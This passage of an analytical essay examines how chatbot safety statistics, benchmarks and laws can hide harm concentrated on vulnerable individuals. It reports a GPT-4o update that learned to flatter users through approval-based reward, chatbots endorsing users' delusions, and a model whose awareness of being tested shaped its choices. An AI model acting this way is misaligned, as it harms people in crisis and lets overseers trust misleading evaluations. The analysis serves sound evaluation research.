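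The chatbot would be failing 560,000 people a week. Counting people instead of messages would help only a little, because the share of users without a failure would drop by at most 0.07 percentage points. The failure becomes obvious only when the tester measures the affected people separately, because their failure rate is 100%.

OpenAI's two percentages also give a rough idea of how often each of these people is exposed. If 0.07% of users send all the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and those messages make up 0.01% of the total, each of these users sends on average one such message for every seven messages the average user sends. If the average user sends 70 messages a week, an affected user sends about ten that show signs.

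### Tests on deliberately hard conversations

Because these conversations are rare in ordinary use, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult examples. For each of the three topics, it chose more than 1,000 conversations because they were likely to draw a bad response. An automated grader then measured how often the model complied with OpenAI's guidelines. The table compares an earlier version of GPT-5 with the October 2025 version. The last two columns show how much failures fell in this test and, by OpenAI's estimate, in real use.

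| Topic | Earlier GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fall in failures, hard test | Fall in failures, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

The main advantage of a test like this is that a jump from 27% to 92% is much easier to see than a change of 0.01 points, so a developer can tell that an update has helped. But OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and the table supports this. On psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the test but by only an estimated 65% in real use.

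For real use, OpenAI published the reductions in failure rates but not the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If these percentages were the weekly share of people who got a bad response, about 39,000 of the 560,000 would still get one each week after the first reduction, and about 3,900 after the second.

Raicu cites a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A company can easily publish a percentage reduction because it shows progress without revealing how many failures remain.

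### The missing rate for a person in crisis

Someone in crisis would want to know how likely the chatbot is to respond badly at some point while they are using it. The message-level score doesn't measure this because it is calculated almost entirely from other people's messages. The hard test excludes those messages, but it uses conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, and its results are counted by conversation rather than by person.

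The answer also depends on how many replies the person receives, and OpenAI hasn't published the failure rate per reply for ordinary crisis conversations.

OpenAI also reports "over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations, without specifying in the text whether this counts replies or whole conversations. At 95%, one in 20 conversations fails if the figure counts whole conversations. If it counts replies and they fail independently, a 20-reply conversation has a 64% chance of containing a failure.

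More recent tests come closer to following one person across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. A request that looks harmless on its own may look different if the user talked about hurting someone the day before. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The model tested was GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default at the time.

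These improvements are again reported without starting points. But if the share of safe responses rose by 52%, it can't have started above 66%, or it would have ended above 100%. So before the change, the model responded unsafely in at least a third of these cases involving harm to others. OpenAI built the cases to be difficult, so that isn't the rate for real users.

### Rare signs and disagreeing experts

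The prevalence estimates depend on a system that detects warning signs, and rare signs are hard to count accurately. Suppose 100 out of a million messages show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. It would flag 90 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, and a developer who counted every flag as a real sign would overestimate their prevalence 11-fold.

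A developer can correct for false alarms by having people check a sample of the flagged messages. Missed cases are much harder to correct for. In this example, the ten that the detector missed are among almost a million unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of those to find one. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so the 0.07% could be too high or too low.

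Even when a conversation is clearly about a crisis, experts may disagree about whether a response is desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician made errors independently and at the same rate, that level of agreement would mean that each misjudged roughly 13% to 18% of the responses. That error rate would be higher than the October model's 8% failure rate in hard conversations on psychosis and mania.

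An automated grader produced the 92% figure, so the clinicians' disagreements don't translate directly into a margin of error, but they do limit how precisely anyone could check the figure. A rise from 27% to 92% is too large to come from differences in judgement alone, but a later rise from 92% to 95% might mean little.

The clinicians' comparisons also showed a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated scores. Compared with GPT-4o, an older model, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses on psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used a different older model as the baseline for its automated scores.

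Epocrates (2026), a medical reference service, summarises a study by outside researchers, McBain and colleagues, of mental health discussions in publicly available chatbot conversations. The researchers call for standardised reporting so that clinicians and regulators can compare chatbots and follow changes over time.

### Emotional use among the heaviest users

Prevalence figures don't show how unevenly use is spread among the people at risk. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined that distribution with data from ChatGPT and a month-long trial.

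The researchers began with people who, on at least one day, had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to it aloud. About 6,000 of these people held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For each cue, the researchers ranked the users by the share of their conversations that contained it.

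Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would overstate how often the cues appeared for most people and understate it for those who encountered them most.

The researchers could link conversations from the same person, so they could also follow changes over time. Among people with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but they became more common for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the increase. Emotional cues also don't necessarily indicate harm, since a lonely person may benefit from a supportive conversation.

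The trial measured well-being directly. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less with other people. However, those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier. The heaviest users socialised significantly less than at the start and had become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also reported more problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy habits). Reporting only the average change in loneliness would have missed this group.

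The trial doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum. People who were already becoming isolated may have used it more. Only 39% of those recruited finished, and if the people who struggled most were more likely to drop out, the results understate the harm.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

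Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

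About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In typical examples, Claude confirmed that a user was the victim of a coordinated conspiracy or had a divine identity. Most often, the user proposed a belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement, so the problem usually grew during the conversation. Claude rarely invented the belief outright.

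Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate.

These ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, and the researchers looked separately for evidence of actual effects. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. The true rate is probably higher, because people rarely return to the same conversation to report what they did next.

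To protect privacy, the researchers didn't link conversations from the same person. The 1,140 severe cases could therefore involve 1,140 people or a few hundred who each had several. The study shows that risk is concentrated in certain topics, but it can't show how concentrated it is among individuals.

The automated ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can label a moderate case as severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise. The difference between 8% and under 1% would probably remain if such errors were corrected, but the 0.076% figure might not.

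In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have already adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and later regretted it. A user who believes the chatbot has revealed the truth has no reason to complain, so a developer that relies on user ratings may miss the people whose beliefs the chatbot has distorted most.

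### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

Six months before it published its prevalence figures, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users approved of, then had to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Models that researchers trained on simulated users had learned to exploit approval in the same way.

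Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

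The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later described the release as "the wrong call".

An A/B test can favour a harmful update even if everyone who is harmed objects. Suppose an update raises approval by one percentage point among 99.9% of users and leads the other 0.1% to give only negative ratings. Average approval still rises by about 0.9 points. The test is also likely to include very few people at high risk. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, about seven of every 10,000 people who tried the new version for a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

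The users most at risk may not object. Someone may give a chatbot a thumbs-up after it has encouraged their anger or delusion, as many of Claude's users did. Breaking down approval by user would not help in that case, because approval is the wrong thing to measure.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update harmed, and users in general could see the flattery. The episode is therefore better evidence that average approval can fail as a safety measure than that the harm fell mostly on a few people. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good.

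### Transcripts from people who report harm

Case reports start with people who say that something went wrong, then trace what led to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the complete chat histories of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a public survey, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. They read every transcript. For some participants, journalists had independently confirmed the events.

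Transcripts like these can show how a failure develops, which message-level statistics can't. A reader can see whether the user or the chatbot first proposed a false belief, and how the chatbot reacted when the user expressed doubt. But everyone in the study had volunteered because they believed they had been harmed. Even if the same chatbot behaviour appeared in all 19 histories, it could also be common among people who weren't harmed.

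*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 written reports from chatbot users and people who knew them. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of the reports (55%). Because the sample includes only reported problems, this figure does not measure the share of all chatbot users who develop delusions. Only 86 reports gave the month and year the harm began, which makes it difficult to check whether the harm came before or after heavy chatbot use.

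*DelusionEval* (2026) builds a test from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief over many messages. The researchers had newer models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories drawn from these transcripts. They checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour associated with such spirals and compared them with the original chatbot's replies.

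The newer models still showed these behaviours, so the problem isn't limited to versions that developers have since replaced. However, each history contains the original chatbot's earlier replies, and a newer model may be continuing a pattern it wouldn't have started. A safer model might have challenged the belief in the first few messages and prevented the conversation from reaching that point. The test measures how a model behaves once a spiral is under way, so it can't show how often the model would start one.

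### Lawsuits over deaths

The most serious reports come from lawsuits. In 2024, according to PolitiFact, a parent sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old boy, and the company denied the allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, later sued OpenAI, and seven other parties also sued the company in November 2025.

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined 12 of the cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding (*Order Re*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among eight of these cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and flattery were design choices that made users psychologically dependent. The judge found the cases similar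 enough to manage together but did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

Many more suits followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did so in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. Four individuals' cases reached the San Francisco court on the same day, and the lawyers expect them to join the combined proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

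Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case that doesn't involve suicide or delusions. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the danger depended on her illness, and a safety rating that ignored the user's context could have missed it.

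OpenAI disputes its responsibility. According to PolitiFact, the company said in the Raine case that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms that prohibit using it for self-harm. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. More generally, OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

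In mid-October 2026, the nine states' claims were still awaiting consideration in nine courts. None of the complaints, replies or orders described here is a finding that ChatGPT caused a death.

### From single cases to rates and causes

A single genuine transcript can prove that a failure happened. If it shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, the developer can no longer claim that its safeguards prevent this, whatever its average score. The transcript may also show how the safeguards failed, for instance if the chatbot gave crisis hotline numbers at first but stopped after several hours. A lawsuit can uncover evidence that researchers would otherwise never see, such as a company's internal test results.

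These cases cannot show how often the failure happens. That would require a denominator, such as the number of people who had similar conversations, which neither lawsuits nor support groups provide. The number of known cases could rise because chatbots became more dangerous, because more people used them, or because publicity led more families to check a relative's chat history. The count also leaves out people who never realised that the chatbot had misled them.

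It is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who is becoming psychotic may spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness, and the conversations may then make the illness worse. A transcript would show the same long, strange exchanges whether the conversations contributed to the illness, resulted from it, or both.

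A count of suicides among chatbot users is weak evidence of whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. If 10 in 100,000 users died by suicide each year, that would be 80,000 deaths among 800 million users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would probably have discussed their distress with ChatGPT. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, they would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year. In either case, tens of thousands of users would still die by suicide, and some families would find disturbing conversations on a relative's phone.

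## What model reports, laws and standards now require

Developers hold most of the data about which users their chatbots fail, so what outsiders can learn depends on what developers publish. Their reports now cover much more than refusals, but most of the figures are still averages. Some laws require results for particular groups or protect each person separately, but none of those described here requires the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to publish the risk to its most exposed users.

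### What the published figures count

The table gives four figures for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic published the refusal score for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and had given the Fable 5 figure in its announcement of that model. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from an update that OpenAI issued before releasing the model. The Mythos 5.2 figure comes from Anthropic's newest system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

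| Model | Published figure | Unit of analysis | Unknown from the figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% of responses didn't facilitate harm | Prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages | The score in the weakest area or language |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% refused, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompts that try to get around cybersecurity safeguards | Whether the same prompts succeed every time |
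| Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Sessions | The rate for a biologist |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | In 43% of transcripts, awareness of being tested shaped a choice | Transcripts of automated audits | What the model would have done if unaware |

OpenAI's result means failures on this test fell from 41% to 8.5%. If the remaining failures are spread thinly over many prompts, an attacker has to keep trying, but if they all come from one technique, an attacker who learns it succeeds every time.

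Developers sometimes describe in words the problems that an average score leaves out. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 was about as safe as earlier models overall, but was worse at handling suicide and self-harm and had weak spots in child safety. A reader who saw only the overall result would have missed these problems, which matter especially to people in crisis and to parents.

In a summary of its safety tests, OpenAI describes Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The test requests came from real use and from people trying to make the model fail, so they were harder than typical traffic. Both averages can improve even if some users meet more refusals. OpenAI also reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This is a result for a defined group,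 but the summary gives no figure for it.

These reports now regularly cover long conversations. Fable 5.1, for example, scored lower than its predecessor on single requests but did about as well in conversations of several turns. The reports less often include results for many attempts at the same request, as VentureBeat's comparison of three developers showed.

The privacy of people in the training data gets even less attention. For example, Google's technical report on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, describes prompting the model with the openings of passages sampled from the training data, then running an automated search for personal information in the text the model had memorised. The search found none. This is useful evidence about a typical passage, but a random sample will usually miss the few documents a model has memorised best, as it did with famous novels, and Google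 didn't calculate a risk for each person. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments on Anthropic's newest card section by section under 37 headings, none of which concerns training-data privacy. It concentrates on what is new in the card, so the absence is only weak evidence about what the card contains.

Reports are also hard to compare because developers choose different formats. In November 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave its automated content-safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed multilingual safety separately, but readers can't tell from a change of a few per cent how often the model fails in any language. OpenAI spreads its results over several documents. In late November 2026, the recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page included cards or addenda for a cybersecurity model, a voice model and GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.2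 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. The list may be incomplete, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have a card.

Anthropic openly describes one kind of concentrated burden in its product information. *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the model's safeguards send many biology questions to Opus 5 and many cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, both less capable models. Anthropic had earlier defended this trade-off by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Affected researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic offers approved organisations the same underlying model under the name Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This gives individuals a remedy that an improvement in the average refusal rate might not, but only if they know about the programme and can show that their work qualifies.

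### Tests that outsiders can't see

If a system card has no score for older users, the developer may never have tested the model for that group, or may have tested it and left out the result. Even a complete set of results depends on which questions someone chose to ask. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built.

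Models can also recognise a test. For the Mythos 5.2 figure in the table, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. The share of such transcripts was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model failed in 1% of the transcripts where it behaved differently because of the test and in 5% of the others, its measured failure rate would be 3.3%, but users would face a rate of 5%. Nobody can correct the measured rate for Mythos 5.2 in this way without knowing both underlying rates.

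Outside reviewers often see only a little more than the public does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assesses part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review of this kind can check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusions, but it can't establish what the company left out. METR expects later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced a policy that gives independent evaluators more access.

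Developers sometimes acknowledge these limits. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### How a grade can hide its worst category

Shared benchmarks solve part of this problem because every developer's models are tested on the same questions, but they were still rare in 2024. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. In response, it tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines four public tests with one of its own, in which testers use common techniques to overcome a model's refusals.

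The index measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. That is better than rewarding refusals alone, but a single score can't show whether a model tends to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, converts scores into grades. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice such as medical guidance. MLCommons uses an automated evaluator to check whether each answer violates the standard for its category, then compares the share of violating answers with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models.

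| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half of the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

Each category gets a grade, and the overall grade applies the same scale to all categories combined. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, and the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts in every category, or 240 in total. A chatbot gives three violating answers in each of 11 categories and 80 in the twelfth, suicide and self-harm. Its total of 113 is 0.47 times the reference total, so its overall grade is "very good". In suicide and self-harm, its rate of violating answers is four times the reference rate, so its grade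 is "poor".

MLCommons publishes the category grades, so a careful reader would notice this, but a customer who sees only the overall grade in an advertisement would not. The category grades are also averages over different kinds of user and wording, and the test uses single prompts instead of conversations. All but the top grade depend on the reference system, so they don't correspond to fixed levels of risk. "Good" could mean a violation rate of 3% if the reference rate were 2%, or 15% if it were 10%.

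These weaknesses are common. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they studied test only predefined risks that researchers already understand. Just five examine effects that other research has documented well but safety tests rarely cover, such as the unequal harm that AI systems do to vulnerable people. Only 72 of the benchmarks specify which risks they don't cover. Of the 36 that distinguish degrees of harm, 14 give a principled reason for their cutoffs.

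Government and company guidance has begun to address how evaluators report results, but it is not binding. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to publish enough information for others to understand and trust a result. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, asks researchers to define what counts as a pass or a fail and to measure both harm and over-refusal.

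### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to report results by group. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give its business customers instructions that include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific persons or groups on whom they will use it. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation that the provider must prepare for regulators includes the system's accuracy for those persons or groups and its overall expected accuracy. Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

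These duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, some kinds of insurance, policing and migration. AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because some people ask it for medical advice.

The Act also lets the provider choose the groups. It sets no minimum size for them and doesn't mention combinations such as older women from a particular ethnic group. A provider could report accuracy separately for men and women and miss a problem that affects only women over 80. The public has no general right to see the documentation in Annex IV. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for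 the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 5 of the Act does protect individuals who use ordinary chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the developer didn't intend this effect, so it could cover a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it. But the ban covers only the kinds of vulnerability that the Act names, which don't include gullibility. It also doesn't require developers to run tests that would find such users.

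Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines largely by their scale. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

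The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes manipulation as a danger to large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that reinforces one user's delusions doesn't fit easily. The incident-reporting rules apply even when only one person is harmed. A signatory must report to the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was probably involved in someone's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports don't go to the public, but they could give regulators evidence about individual cases that no benchmark would produce.

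### Anonymity for every person in the training data

European data protection law deals with individuals more directly. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models after Ireland's regulator asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. If it does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to the model itself.

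The board set two conditions. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

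An average is inadequate because the board's test for anonymity covers "any data subject". If an attacker is certain to extract the data of ten people out of ten million and can learn nothing about the rest, the average chance of extraction is one in a million, but the model wouldn't be anonymous under that test. Risk was similarly uneven in the medical models that Knolle and colleagues audited.

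Regulators are to decide case by case, using the developer's documentation. The board lists attacks that a developer's tests may need to cover, including membership inference, reconstruction of training data and verbatim repetition. It doesn't explain how to summarise the results, and it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A developer might therefore submit a dataset-wide attack score, in which case a regulator applying the opinion carefully would have to ask for the highest individual scores.

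The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. If a model fails the test, the GDPR continues to apply, so the developer needs a legal basis for processing the data and has to respect people's rights over their data. Failing the test doesn't make the model illegal.

### Small groups under New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules specify the groups the audit must cover. It must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, which makes 14 intersectional categories in the official template.

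For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category.

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and the most selected category has a selection rate of 20%. Another category has 150 applicants, or 1.5% of the total, and the tool selects six of them, a rate of 4%. The category's impact ratio is 0.20, by far the lowest in the audit, but the auditor can omit it. The low rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a 20% rate would mean about 30 selections.

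Even when the exemption applies, the summary must give the number of applicants in the omitted category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the omission, so readers can calculate the missing ratio by dividing 4% by 20%. But a reader who looks only for the lowest published ratio will see a larger group's ratio instead.

The more serious flaw is that the limit is a percentage, although the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people used to calculate it. In an audit of one million applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 19,000, which is more than enough for a precise estimate. In an audit of 1,000, the auditor would have to include a category of 20. If the true selection rate for those 20 were also 20%, there would be a 7% chance that the tool selected one or none, giving the group a measured impact ratio of 0.25 or less.

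The law also leaves out age and disability, and it sets no minimum ratio for tools. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one case of non-compliance in a review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

### Crisis referrals and catastrophic harm

State laws on companion chatbots focus on the people at risk. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish a similar procedure and adds protections for users they know are minors, such as regular reminders to take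 a break. It also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

Both laws define companion chatbots by their social or emotional role, so it is open to dispute whether they cover general assistants that some people use as companions. They also require a procedure but don't set a minimum success rate for it. Operators whose detectors missed one in 20 suicidal users, or even half of them, could each have a procedure on paper, although California does require evidence-based methods.

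From July 2027, chatbot operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. This count has no denominator, so an operator whose chatbot recognises 1,000 of 1,000 crises will report the same 1,000 referrals as one whose chatbot recognises 1,000 of 10,000. An operator that improved its detector would report more referrals, which a newspaper might mistake for a rise in danger. The count also doesn't distinguish 1,000 people who each received one referral from 100 who received ten each.

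SB 53, California's main law on the most advanced models, also took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sixty deaths after 60 separate conversations would probably not qualify, because each would be its own incident. This limit is reasonable for a law about disasters, but it means that compliance with SB 53 is not evidence about risks that fall on one user at a time.

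### NIST's guidance and the White House accord

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. In January 2026 it released a draft, AI 800-2, on how to choose and run automated benchmarks for language models, and how to analyse and report the results. A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, followed in February.

AI 800-3 separates two things that a score can mean. One is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in the test, and the other is its expected accuracy on the wider set of similar questions from which they came. The uncertainty is larger for the wider set, because another selection of questions might have been easier or harder. To estimate it, NIST uses a model that gives every question its own difficulty. In a simple version for safety failures,

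log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b,

where p is the chance of failure on a prompt, a describes the AI model's general tendency to fail, and b describes how risky that prompt is compared with a typical one. If a is −7, a typical prompt fails about 0.09% of the time. A prompt with b = 5 fails 12% of the time.

This approach helps detect concentrated risk because it estimates the spread between prompts as well as the average. A tester could add a similar term for each user. But the standard version assumes that the b values follow a bell curve and, like other forms of partial pooling, may understate the risk of a rare and exceptional prompt. NIST demonstrated the method on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where failures are common. Safety failures are rarer, so there is much less data for estimating the spread.

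NIST's guidance on differential privacy, SP 800-226, deals with individuals more explicitly. The final version, published in March 2025, helps organisations judge claims about a system's privacy guarantee. It stresses that the parameter ε means little until the developer states the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee protects. That unit can be one event, such as a single hospital visit, or everything one person contributed. Applying this distinction would have exposed the gap Knolle and colleagues found between protecting records and protecting patients.

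SP 800-226 also warns that the noise added for privacy can distort results more for small groups. Adding 10 to a count changes it by 1% if the count is 1,000 and by 50% if it is 20. The guidance applies only to organisations that choose differential privacy, and no rule requires the developers of leading chatbots to use it.

A more demanding American standard may come from the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. It is too early to tell whether these standards will address risks to individuals, since they could specify who must approve a release without specifying what anyone must measure.

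## What an evaluation standard should require

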